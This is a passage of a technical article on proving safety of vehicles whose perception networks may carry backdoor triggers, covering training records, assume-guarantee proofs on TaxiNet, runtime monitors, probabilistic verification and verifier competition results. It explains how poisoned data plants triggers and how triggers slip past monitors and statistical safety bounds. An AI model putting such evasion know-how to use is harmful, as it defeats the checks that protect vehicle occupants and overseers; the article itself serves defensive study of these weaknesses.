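These methods compute the largest r that a prediction withstands. They cannot measure how many examples an attacker has altered, so the buyer has to decide whether the attacker could have exceeded r. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues cite attacks that severely compromise a model by altering less than 1% of the training data. For MNIST, 1% is 600 images, more than twice the 254 alterations that the best partition in the table withstands.

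The buyer can sometimes get a stronger guarantee by counting contributors instead of images, since the voting argument also holds when the unit of data is a contributor. If all the data from one contributor go to the same sub-model, that contributor can change only one vote, however many images they have altered. A certificate of size nine then covers nine dishonest contributors. The guarantee fails if one person can register under many names, so the buyer has to check identities.

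The count must also include everything that influences training. Many networks start from weights that somebody else trained on other data. If those weights already contain a backdoor, all 50 sub-models may inherit it and vote for the attacker's label. Both the false-label version of partitioning and the test on retinal scans rely on features learned beforehand from data assumed to be clean.

Finally, the buyer must be sure that the certified procedure produced the network they are using, since a dishonest supplier could edit the weights afterwards. Buyers who train the network themselves know this, but others need a way to check.

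### What a training record could add

A supplier could make such checks possible by keeping a record of the training. The record would list the code, starting weights, random seed, order of the examples and software environment, along with cryptographic fingerprints of the dataset and the finished weights. Anyone with the same data could then repeat the training and compare the results. The record would also supply the details needed for the reachable-weight and exact methods, because their certificates apply only to one set of starting weights and one order of examples.

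Partitioning makes spot checks practical because the sub-models are independent and their training is repeatable. Suppose the supplier commits to the fingerprints of all 50 sub-models, and the buyer then retrains ten chosen at random. To turn a vote of 35 to 15 into a tie, the supplier must have tampered with at least ten sub-models. The buyer has about an 8% chance of picking none of those ten. At the training speed that Levine and Feizi report for CIFAR-10, retraining ten sub-models takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

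The check is weaker for close votes. With a vote of 28 to 22, tampering with three sub-models is enough for a tie, and the buyer would miss all three about half the time. The comparison also requires retraining to reproduce the weights exactly, which may require the same hardware and software because of rounding differences. A supplier that can't reveal the data could instead provide a cryptographic proof of training like the one Goldwasser and colleagues suggested, but this would take much more computation.

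A training record shows what the supplier did with the data but not whether the data were clean. A supplier who collects the images could paint a white square on a fifth of them, give them false labels, train exactly as agreed and hand over an accurate record. Retraining would reproduce the backdoor. If the original contributors signed their data, the buyer could see which examples came from people they trust and set r to the number of other contributors or examples. If the supplier provided all the data, r is the size of the whole training set, and none of these methods can give a useful certificate.

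## How can a vehicle be proved safe without analysing its whole perception network?

A buyer who can certify neither the network nor its training can still ask for the whole-vehicle guarantee described in the first section. The rest of the vehicle is usually much simpler than the network, so engineers can try to prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the network's outputs meet some condition.

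### The assume-guarantee rule

Assume-guarantee reasoning proves a system safe by proving each part correct under stated assumptions about the other parts. For a vehicle that steers by camera, two parts are enough:

- M₁ is the controller together with the vehicle's dynamics, meaning how the vehicle moves in response to commands.
- M₂ is the camera together with the perception network, which turns images into the position readings that the controller uses.

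Let P be the safety property, such as "the aircraft never leaves the taxiway", and let A be an assumption about the readings. The rule is:

if M₁ satisfies P whenever the readings satisfy A, and M₂ always satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

The difficulty lies in choosing A. Hardly any real network satisfies "every reading is correct". Every network satisfies "the readings can be anything", but few vehicles are safe under that assumption. The most useful choice is the weakest assumption, the least demanding A that suffices. It has the property that, for every possible M₂,

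M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P exactly when M₂ satisfies A.

The weakest assumption therefore separates the perception errors that can cause an accident from those that can't.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed this kind of proof for systems with deep networks. Earlier frameworks had either left such networks out or searched for failures without proving safety. Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The proof about M₁ shows that the car stops in time if the network outputs "red". The remaining step is to prove that the network outputs "red" for images of red lights.

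One proposal is to verify the network one region of inputs at a time. An algorithm groups training images that are close together and share a label. A verifier such as Reluplex then tries to prove that the network assigns that label to every input within some distance of the group's centre. While the car drives, a guard checks whether each new image lies in a proved region. If an image doesn't, the car takes a fail-safe action.

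The 2018 paper only sketches the braking proof. The regions it reports come from aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs each, which Katz and colleagues had verified. The verifier proved 177 regions safe, 125 of them against every wrong label and 52 against particular ones. A 1,000 × 600 pixel camera image has 1.8 million inputs, and a new photograph would rarely lie close to the centre of a proved region. The guard would probably catch many triggers, but only because it would also stop the car for most ordinary images.

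### A taxiway with three positions

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes the weakest assumption from M₁ alone. In a small example, an aircraft can be at the left edge, centre or right edge of a taxiway, and starts at the centre. At each step the network outputs one of these positions. The controller steers straight ahead if the output is "centre", right if it is "left" and left if it is "right".

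A turn from the centre takes the aircraft to an edge, where it still points outwards. If it then turns back immediately, it returns to the centre; otherwise, it leaves the taxiway. The table gives the aircraft's next position.

| True position | Reading "left" | Reading "centre" | Reading "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge | centre | off | off |
| Centre | right edge | centre | left edge |
| Right edge | off | off | centre |

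Working backwards from "off" gives the weakest assumption. Four readings lead directly to "off", so the assumption has to forbid them. Each edge still has one safe reading, so the assumption can allow every reading at the centre. All four forbidden readings are wrong readings at an edge, and the aircraft reaches an edge only after a wrong reading at the centre. The weakest assumption is therefore that the network never gives two wrong readings in a row.

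For larger models, the method has five steps:

1. Check that M₁ is safe with perfect readings, which exposes faults in the controller itself.
2. Represent M₁ as a finite graph of states, with one error state for every violation of P.
3. Treat a state as an error if the vehicle can go from it to the error state before the next reading, since no reading could then prevent the violation.
4. If the same observed sequence could lead to several states and one of them is an error, treat the whole sequence as an error.
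5. Remove the error sequences. The remaining sequences form the assumption.

The network does not appear in any of these steps, so its size makes no difference.

### Steering an aircraft along a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the method to an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer perception network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The safety property is that the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

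The simplest model divides the distance and the heading into three ranges each, giving nine possible readings. The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight. With perfect readings, the model never violates either limit. For arbitrary readings, the model of M₁ has 99 states, and an assumption that refers only to the network's outputs has 7 states. With 101 distance ranges, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

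The weakest assumption tolerates many errors. If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the line and heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right, it has to turn left at once. Three of the nine readings make the controller do so. One is correct, and the other two get either the distance or the heading wrong. If the aircraft is at the centre and pointing straight ahead, all nine readings are acceptable, because the controller can still correct a wrong turn at the next step.

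Each condition concerns a single image and has the form "if the aircraft is in state s, the reading must belong to the set E(s)". Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that meets all these conditions satisfies the weakest assumption. They did not try to prove that TaxiNet meets them. That would require a mathematical model of the camera and of everything that might appear in front of it, which they consider infeasible. They suggest using the conditions to train and test the network, and the output-only assumption to monitor the readings while the aircraft moves.

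### What is left to prove about triggers

The proof about M₁ holds whether or not the network has a backdoor, because it covers every sequence of readings that satisfies A, whatever caused them. In the three-position example, a trigger that affects a single image does no harm if the next reading is correct, but a sticker that stays in view for two images can send the aircraft off the taxiway.

The proof depends on an accurate model of the controller. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an ordinary feedback controller by poisoning the data used to tune it, so M₁ has to describe the controller as built.

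Completing the proof requires showing that the network satisfies A even when a trigger is present. The conditions on single images make this easier than proving that every reading is correct, because a verifier can ignore images taken at the centre with the aircraft pointing straight ahead and only has to exclude dangerous readings elsewhere.

However, the certificates against patch triggers described earlier would not be enough. A certificate with θ = 0.9 allows a trigger that works on half of the images. In the three-position example, two wrong readings in a row are dangerous. If the trigger's effects on different images were independent, it would have about a one in four chance of affecting both of two given images, and two wrong readings in a row would almost certainly occur on a long taxiway. Proving safety therefore requires a guarantee for each image the camera might take, or at least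 for enough of them to rule out dangerous sequences.

### What the readings alone can reveal

The alternative is to detect violations of A while the vehicle is moving. But the weakest assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, and the aircraft has a perception network because that position is unavailable. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues therefore also computed the version that refers only to readings.

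In the three-position example, if the aircraft was at the centre, the output-only version requires "right" to follow "left" and "left" to follow "right". If the network outputs "left" twice in a row, the monitor stops the aircraft before the controller acts on the second reading.

This works without a position sensor because the monitor can calculate the position by dead reckoning, from the known starting point and the commands since then. The size of the TaxiNet monitor fits this explanation. In the simplest model, the aircraft can reach seven of the nine combinations of distance and heading, and the monitor has seven states. If the finer models follow the same rules of movement, the aircraft can reach 3n + 1 combinations in a model with n + 1 distance ranges. This formula matches the size of each of the paper's seven assumptions.

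Within the model, the monitor protects the aircraft against any sequence of readings, including one chosen by an attacker, if stopping is safe. However, it makes the aircraft stop frequently. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues used TaxiNet's measured errors to estimate the probability that the monitor would intervene. This probability approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, but grows much more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network.

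Real aircraft don't follow a model exactly. Suppose a gust of wind can push the aircraft from the centre to either edge between readings. The table below compares two journeys that start at the centre.

| Step | Gust, correct readings | No gust, triggered readings |
|---|---|---|
| Position before the first reading | left edge | centre |
| First reading | "left" | "left" |
| Position after turning right | centre | right edge |
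| Second reading | "centre" | "centre" |
| Position after going straight | centre | off the taxiway |

The readings and commands are the same in both journeys, so a monitor that receives nothing else must either stop the aircraft in both or let it continue in both, however much computing power it has.

In such cases, the method of Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues treats a sequence as unsafe if it could lead to an error. With gusts, the aircraft might already be at either edge when the first reading arrives. "Left" is unsafe at the right edge, "right" is unsafe at the left edge, and "centre" is unsafe at both. The output-only assumption is therefore empty, so the monitor would never let the aircraft move. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption can be empty when it refers to too little information.

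An independent position sensor, such as a satellite receiver, removes the ambiguity. During the triggered journey, the receiver would place the aircraft at the right edge when the network outputs "centre", a combination the weakest assumption rules out. The monitor can then stop the aircraft before the controller acts. In the journey with the gust, the receiver and the network agree, and the aircraft continues. The receiver only needs to be accurate enough to tell the three positions apart.

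### How many sensors the monitor needs

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives a general condition for guaranteeing safety in a simplified linear model of a mobile phone network. An attacker controls up to q of the measurements that a monitor receives, and the monitor may interrupt the system only after it has left its normal operating range. Suppose the measurements are free of noise and the attacker can steer the system into the states that the measurements hide. Then the monitor can guarantee safety if and only if, after any 2q measurements are removed, the rest still determine everything that matters for safety.

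For sensors that each measure position directly, the condition amounts to a majority vote. If one of three sensors is corrupted, the other two agree and outvote it, but if there are only two sensors and they disagree, the monitor cannot determine which is wrong.

Designers need fewer sensors if they know in advance which ones an attacker can't influence. A single trusted position sensor is then enough, even if every other sensor is corrupt. In Al-Eryani's example with six radio cells, three trusted counters raised the number of corrupted measurements the monitor could withstand from two to six, which was every untrusted measurement. The paper is a preprint about radio networks and does not test a vehicle, but its impossibility argument has the same form as the two taxiing journeys and also holds with noisy measurements.

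Some recent methods try to do without a trusted sensor by estimating how wrong a reading could be. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) replace each TaxiNet reading with a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. Their shield allows a command only if it is safe for every state in the set. The probability is valid only if the images in use are statistically like the calibration images. An attacker who puts a trigger beside the taxiway breaks this condition, because the calibration images contained no trigger.

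*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes weakest assumptions as analogous to perception contracts, which list the acceptable readings for each true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, reverse such a contract because the true state is unknown on the road. For each reading, a model learned from data gives the states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them.

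In simulated cruise control across various weather conditions and road scenarios, the correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system violated safety. It increased completion time by only 2.8% on average. None of the scenarios involved a backdoor. Suppose a trigger makes the network estimate that a car is 60 metres ahead when it is 10. If the ordinary errors in the data were only a few metres, the set of distances for that reading would not include the true one, and the controller would not brake.

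### Having somewhere safe to go

Detecting a bad reading only helps if the vehicle can still do something safe. In the usual arrangement, called Simplex, a complex, unverified controller drives in normal conditions, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified one before the vehicle reaches an unsafe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, combines Simplex with assume-guarantee reasoning, so that the monitor switches controllers when the assumptions behind the proof no longer hold.

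The monitor has to switch while the system is in a state from which the fallback controller can still keep it safe, with an allowance for sensor error and the monitor's own delay. Al-Eryani calls such states recoverable and distinguishes them from safe states. For example, an aircraft moving fast towards the edge of a taxiway is safe while it is still on the tarmac, but not recoverable if it is too late to brake.

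Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a design from Collins Aerospace that does this for aircraft on the ground. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centre line without using the network:

- One adds up velocity measurements from GPS. The system normally uses this estimate.
- Another finds the painted line with conventional image processing. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
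- The last adds up acceleration measurements from inertial sensors, for use when both of the others are missing. Its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² amounts to 8 metres after 40 seconds.

The system commands normal speed, slow or halt based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The software that selects the estimate and issues the command is generated from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

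The Collins team trained one network only on morning images and used it in the afternoon to provoke errors. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration did not include a backdoor, but the GPS and inertial monitors respond to the aircraft's position, whatever caused the error. A sticker that causes errors in the network has no effect on either of them. The image-processing monitor offers less protection, because a false line painted on the ground could cause errors in both it and the network.

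A shared weakness like this can also defeat the fallback. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that faults in shared sensors, models or timing can undermine both the check on a command and the fallback. In the *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead and rejects commands that would make the car unsafe or its mission impossible. When it rejects a command, a fallback controller follows the lane at reduced speed. If that controller located the lane with the same backdoored network, the trigger would still affect the car's steering.

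The same caution applies to monitors that contain learned parts. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes checking conditions on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a trained network represents an image. Engineers can then specify conditions that are hard to express as positions and speeds, such as a robot not dropping an object before it reaches the deposit box. This method would protect against a backdoor only if the embeddings came from a network that the suspect supplier had no part in training.

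Even a monitor that never misses a danger gives the attacker some control. Al-Eryani shows that a monitor can remain safe by considering every state consistent with its measurements and switching to a fallback if any is too close to the limit. But an attacker who can push the system to the switching threshold can force the fallback at will. A sticker beside a taxiway could stop every passing aircraft that uses the backdoored network. That would be expensive but usually harmless, whereas a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. A safe fallback for the car might have to include reaching the hard shoulder, which requires more information about its surroundings and is harder to verify.

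If the vehicle has neither a proof that the network satisfies A nor a sensor that can reveal violations, the conditional proof gives no estimate of the danger. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contract-based methods cannot quantify how safe a system is when its perception component violates the contract.

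## What do safety proofs based on measured perception errors say about triggers?

Some methods measure how often the perception network makes each kind of mistake and use those rates to bound the probability of an accident. The vehicle then doesn't have to be safe for every possible reading. But the measurements usually come from images without triggers, on which a backdoored network behaves normally.

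### Replacing the network with a table

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied this approach to TaxiNet, the taxiway network from the previous section. They used 11,108 images labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. They divided distance from the centre line into five ranges and heading into three, then counted how often the network confused one range with another. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified its heading as "straight" in 67.5% of images, "left" in 30.4% and "right" in 2.1%.

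The resulting table, called a confusion matrix, replaces both the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a random reading using the table's probabilities for the aircraft's true state. The controller responds to the reading, and the aircraft's dynamics determine the next state. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. For 30 steps, this took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop, since the network's size again doesn't affect the computation time.

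Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the test images are independent samples from it. The Markov chain also requires errors in successive readings to be independent once the true states are known.

Their published table makes it possible to work out one short accident by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. If the network outputs "centre, pointing left", the controller turns right, and the aircraft ends up right of the line, pointing right. If the network repeats the same output, the controller turns right again and the aircraft exceeds its heading limit of 35 degrees. The model treats distance and heading errors as independent, so the probabilities are

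- 0.842 × 0.304 ≈ 0.256 for the reading at the centre
- 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.036 for the reading to the right of the line

and their product is about 0.009. If a trigger stays in view for both images and always produces the output "centre, pointing left", the probability is 1.

### A separate table for each condition

A single table can hide conditions in which the network performs badly. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Their method therefore uses one table per environment condition. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. The analysis has four steps:

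1. Build a Markov chain for each condition from its table, the controller and the dynamics. The chain has one error state, which it never leaves.
2. Summarise each scenario by a vector b and a matrix A. For each starting state, b gives the probability of an error during the scenario, and A gives the probability of finishing in each state without one.
3. Combine the summaries for a sequence of scenarios. Two scenarios in a row have the matrix A₁A₂ and the error vector b₁ + A₁b₂.
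4. Let x be the unknown probabilities of the starting states. The error probability is x · b, which is linear in x, so linear programming can find the worst start within any stated limits.

These steps require a known sequence of scenarios. For an unknown one, Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the starting probabilities that every scenario preserves. Suppose that, from any start that satisfies φ, every scenario has an error probability of at most ε and, if no error occurs, ends with φ still true. Then any k scenarios, in any order, have a total error probability of at most

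1 − (1 − ε)^k.

One example from Watson and colleagues has a single scenario and two safe states. From state 1, the scenario ends in state 1 with probability 0.6, in state 2 with probability 0.2 and in an error with probability 0.2. From state 2, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Let φ require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. An error is then most likely when the starting probabilities are 0.7 for state 1 and 0.3 for state 2, which give an error probability of 0.17. This exceeds the bound of 0.15 that Watson and colleagues give. If no error occurs, φ still holds at the end, so the rule gives a bound of 1 − 0.83², or 0.311, for two runs, slightly above the exact worst case of 0.301.

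The search for a suitable φ for a real system starts with a value of ε, and φ requires every scenario to have an error probability of at most ε. A solver then checks whether φ still holds after each scenario. If it doesn't, the search continues with a larger ε.

They applied the method to TaxiNet and to a simulated F1Tenth, a small model racing car. The car's network estimates its position from 21 laser distance measurements, and the conditions are left turns, right turns and straight segments. An error means hitting the edge of the track or failing to finish a segment within 30 steps. The table gives the highest error probability when the vehicle has at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and pointing straight ahead.

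| System | Sequence of scenarios | Highest error probability |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | bright, bright | 0.030 |
| TaxiNet | bright, dark | 0.323 |
| TaxiNet | dark, dark | 0.551 |
| TaxiNet | two scenarios with one table for all images | 0.307 |
| F1Tenth | four straight segments | 0.00 |
| F1Tenth | four right turns | 0.069 |
| F1Tenth | four left turns | 0.338 |
| F1Tenth | right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 |

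With a single table for all images, the analysis would greatly overstate the danger in bright light and understate it in the dark.

The bounds for unknown sequences are much weaker. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the smallest ε reported is 0.306, so the bound on the error probability reaches 97% after ten scenarios. For the car, ε is 0.74 with all three kinds of segment and 0.13 without left turns. Watson and colleagues advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are simplified.

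The method also assumes that the condition and the vehicle's state together determine the distribution of readings. A trigger violates this assumption, because two images taken from the same position in the same light can produce very different readings if only one contains the trigger.

### Three misreadings in a row

Suppose a car's network misreads each image with probability 0.05, and three misreadings in a row cause an accident. If the errors are independent, the probability for a given window of three images is

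0.05³ = 0.000125.

If a trigger is visible in all three images and always causes a misreading, the probability is 1. The calculation is correct for its model, but the model doesn't describe a car that passes a trigger. The images used to measure the 0.05 contained no trigger, and the errors are no longer independent because the trigger causes all of them.

Independence is doubtful even without an attacker. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) point out that successive images are not independent, even if a network processes each one separately. They use the smallest single-image error probability as an upper bound on the probability that every image is misread, which does not require independence. For the three images, this bound is 0.05, or 400 times the original figure. *The missing link* (2021), which presents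 a safety argument for perception, allows the formula that connects single errors to sequences to vary with conditions, because rain, for example, can cause repeated errors.

How perception errors cluster in time can matter more than how often they occur. In the driving simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate for the other vehicle above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. A trigger that stays in view can create one long gap while barely changing the average detection rate.

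The bound of 0.05 does not cover triggers either, because a trigger changes the single-image probability itself. Clean validation data will not show the change, as *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) notes.

A few triggers can be enough to push a system past its safety target. In an example by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 km and fails to detect fewer than one in 1,000 of them, so it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If one obstacle in 1,000 carried a trigger that always hid it from the network, the bound on the collision rate would roughly double. Road statistics can't show what share of obstacles will carry triggers, because an attacker decides where to put them.

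### Adding a scenario for the trigger

If engineers know or suspect a particular trigger, they can photograph it in every relevant position and measure the network's errors on those images. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark for autonomous driving, includes backdoor scenarios in which a trigger makes a poisoned object detector falsely identify objects. Similar data could fill a separate table for Watson and colleagues' method. Their rule for unknown sequences would then cover a trigger that can appear at any time, without an estimate of how often attacks happen.

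Triggered images need their own table. If one in every 1,000 three-image windows contains a trigger that always causes a misreading in all three images, the true probability of three misreadings in a window is about 0.0011. Mixing triggered and ordinary images raises the average error rate only from 5% to 5.1%. Treating the misreadings as independent at that rate gives a probability of 0.00013, which is too low by a factor of more than eight.

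Even with a separate table, the trigger's results on successive images may not be independent. If the trigger works on 90% of images, multiplying gives a probability of 0.729 that it works on three in a row, but the true probability can be as high as 0.9 if its failures tend to occur together.

This repair works only if the engineers know the trigger beforehand, and the result covers only the triggers they photographed. The result may also just show that the vehicle is unsafe. If a trigger scenario always ends in an accident, ε is 1, and the bound is also 1 for any sequence that may include that scenario.

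### Allowing for uncertainty in the table

A table based on a finite number of images only estimates the error probabilities. None of the 2,101 TaxiNet images in which the aircraft pointed left produced the reading "right", so the table gives this error a probability of zero. But those images show only, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below about 0.14%. When Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the whole system, they left out errors that never occurred in the data and could not compute the intervals for more than four steps within two hours.

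In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each probability with an interval. They divide the distance to an obstacle into ranges and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. For 95% confidence overall with 40 ranges, each interval needs 99.875% confidence. They then widen the intervals to allow for changes in the detection rate within a range, estimating the size of these changes from a curve fitted to all the data. If that estimate is large enough, the final interval contains the true probability of safety with the chosen confidence.

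They tested the method in a driving simulator, with the YOLO11 object detector controlling a car's emergency brakes. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. At every range width they tried, models built from simple estimates gave intervals that missed the true probability of safety, while the widened intervals contained it but gave looser bounds. In a separate test with simulated perception, the bounds became quite loose when the ranges were wide.

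These intervals do not account for triggers, because they allow only for chance variation in samples from the same distribution. If a network misreads 500 of 10,000 ordinary images, a 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%. Even at 5.4%, the probability of three independent misreadings is only about 0.00016. Collecting more ordinary images narrows the interval around 5%, but the probability of three misreadings with a trigger present is still 1.

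The same limitation applies to methods that do not assume that images are independent. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) derives error bounds from whole journeys. In the simplest version of this idea, engineers record the largest error in each of 99 test journeys and sort these errors from smallest to largest. With a probability of at least 95%, the largest error in a new journey will not exceed the 95th value. Errors within a journey can depend on each other in any way, but a trigger breaks this guarantee, as it does for Scarbro and colleagues' shield, because the test journeys contained no triggers.

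Engineers can use both kinds of interval without knowing a trigger, but neither kind covers one.

### Using worst-case error sets

Another option is to drop the probabilities and list the readings that could occur in each state. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) replaces the perception system with a function that gives a set of possible readings, and requires the vehicle to be safe whichever reading occurs. Like the conditional proofs in the previous section, such a proof covers unknown triggers, provided the sets contain everything a trigger can make the network output. The proof holds whether or not the errors are independent.

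The drawback is that the proof often fails. In the three-image example, a set that allows the misreading at every step also allows three misreadings in a row, so the car cannot be proved safe. The proof can succeed with a smaller set, but then someone has to show that the network's readings stay inside that set even when a trigger is present.

### Limiting the number of affected images

A less demanding approach lets the attacker choose the network's reading for only a limited number of images. The table gives the highest probability of three misreadings in a row when a trigger controls some of the images in the window and the network misreads the others at its usual rate of 0.05.

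| Images the trigger controls | Other errors independent | No assumption about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000125 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

This works for unknown triggers, but something has to enforce the limit. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool that proves safety under a similar limit, where a control program may miss at most m of any K consecutive deadlines. Engineers would have to adapt it for triggers, because a missed deadline differs from a reading an attacker has chosen.

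An ordinary sticker would exceed a limit of two images. If a car travels at 20 metres per second, takes ten images per second and can recognise the sticker from 30 metres away, the trigger appears in about 15 images. Designers could enforce the limit by alternating images between two networks from different suppliers. If only one network has the backdoor and the trigger does not fool the other, the trigger controls the output for at most two of any three consecutive images.

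However, the car passes through many windows while the sticker is in view. Suppose the backdoored network reads eight of the 15 images and the honest network reads the seven in between. A single ordinary misreading by the honest network then produces three misreadings in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one such misreading is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

The limit is more useful if the vehicle can tolerate more misreadings. If an accident required ten misreadings in a row, the honest network would have to make five of them. The probability of that in a given window would be about 0.0000003 if errors were independent, but without assuming independence the bound would still be 0.05.

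## How large a network can be verified, and what does that mean for language models?

When no other part of a system can catch a trigger's effect, verification has to cover the network itself, and the network's size becomes an obstacle. Verifiers have settled questions about a network with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but only for one image at a time. The largest networks that Pham and Sun certified free of patch triggers in 2022 have about 50,000 parameters.

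### What verifiers solved in 2025

The annual verification competition gives the broadest evidence about general tools. Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools completed the 2025 edition, which had 16 regular benchmarks, each backed by at least half of the teams, and 9 extended ones. Each benchmark is a set of related properties whose time limits could total at most six hours. A benchmark with 18 properties therefore allowed an average of at most 20 minutes per property. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scored 100 and the others scored proportionally, so a tool could score 100 without solving the whole benchmark.

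Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition held its seventh edition in Lisbon in July 2026, again with standard file formats and hardware. The table gives 2025 results for α,β-CROWN, which won that year.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
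| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Generated road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 0.017–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small photographs, 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
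| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, is the largest network in the competition. Each of its 18 properties is that changing certain pixels of a photograph cannot alter the label the network assigns. Some properties allow changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 colour values. The tool nnenum proved 14 of them without a graphics processor. However, the benchmark's description does not state how much each value may change, and tiny changes are much easier to prove harmless than a patch that completely replaces the pixels it covers.

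Verifiers have improved much on small networks. The original runs on the collision avoidance properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 properties, each within a 116-second limit.

Tools sometimes marked a property as proved without having proved it. NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties for photographs with 100 labels as proved. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 of NNV's results conflicted with a counterexample. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. The organisers at first accepted all 190 results. In a second scoring, they allowed counterexamples a tolerance of one millionth because rounding differs between machines. NNV then lost points for 19 results and fell from first place to last on this benchmark.

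In another benchmark, every property is false, but the counterexamples are hard to find, as backdoor triggers are. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA wrongly reported 18.

### Why parameter count misleads

α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 property but left three in eight undecided for vision transformers with about 1/1,800 as many parameters. A transformer is the design behind current language models, in which each part of the input draws on information from the other parts. The comparison overstates the gap, because the designers of the transformer benchmark had already removed properties that simple linear bounds could prove and most of those that a search could refute. Still, parameter count is clearly a poor guide to difficulty.

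In many cases, the set of inputs matters more than the number of parameters. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. Many of their weights are also zero, because the designers rewrote a branching network as an ordinary layered one.

The road-image networks use a related shortcut. A generator network turns five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle and four for the surroundings, into a camera image, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats both as one network with five inputs. Another benchmark does the same for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and six tools settled all 60 of its properties. The generator serves as a mathematical model of the camera, which the TaxiNet proofs lacked. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce,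 so it does not cover a sticker trigger if the generator never learned to produce images with a sticker beside the taxiway.

A ReLU unit is stable if its input stays on one side of zero for every network input in the set being verified, and unstable otherwise. A verifier needs loose bounds or case splits only for unstable units.

Two networks can compute the same function with different numbers of unstable units. Suppose z lies between 0 and 1. Then ReLU(z) is simply z, and the unit is stable. The expression

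ReLU(z − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z) + 0.5

also equals z, but both of its units are unstable. At z = 0.5, the linear bounds described in the first section put its value anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

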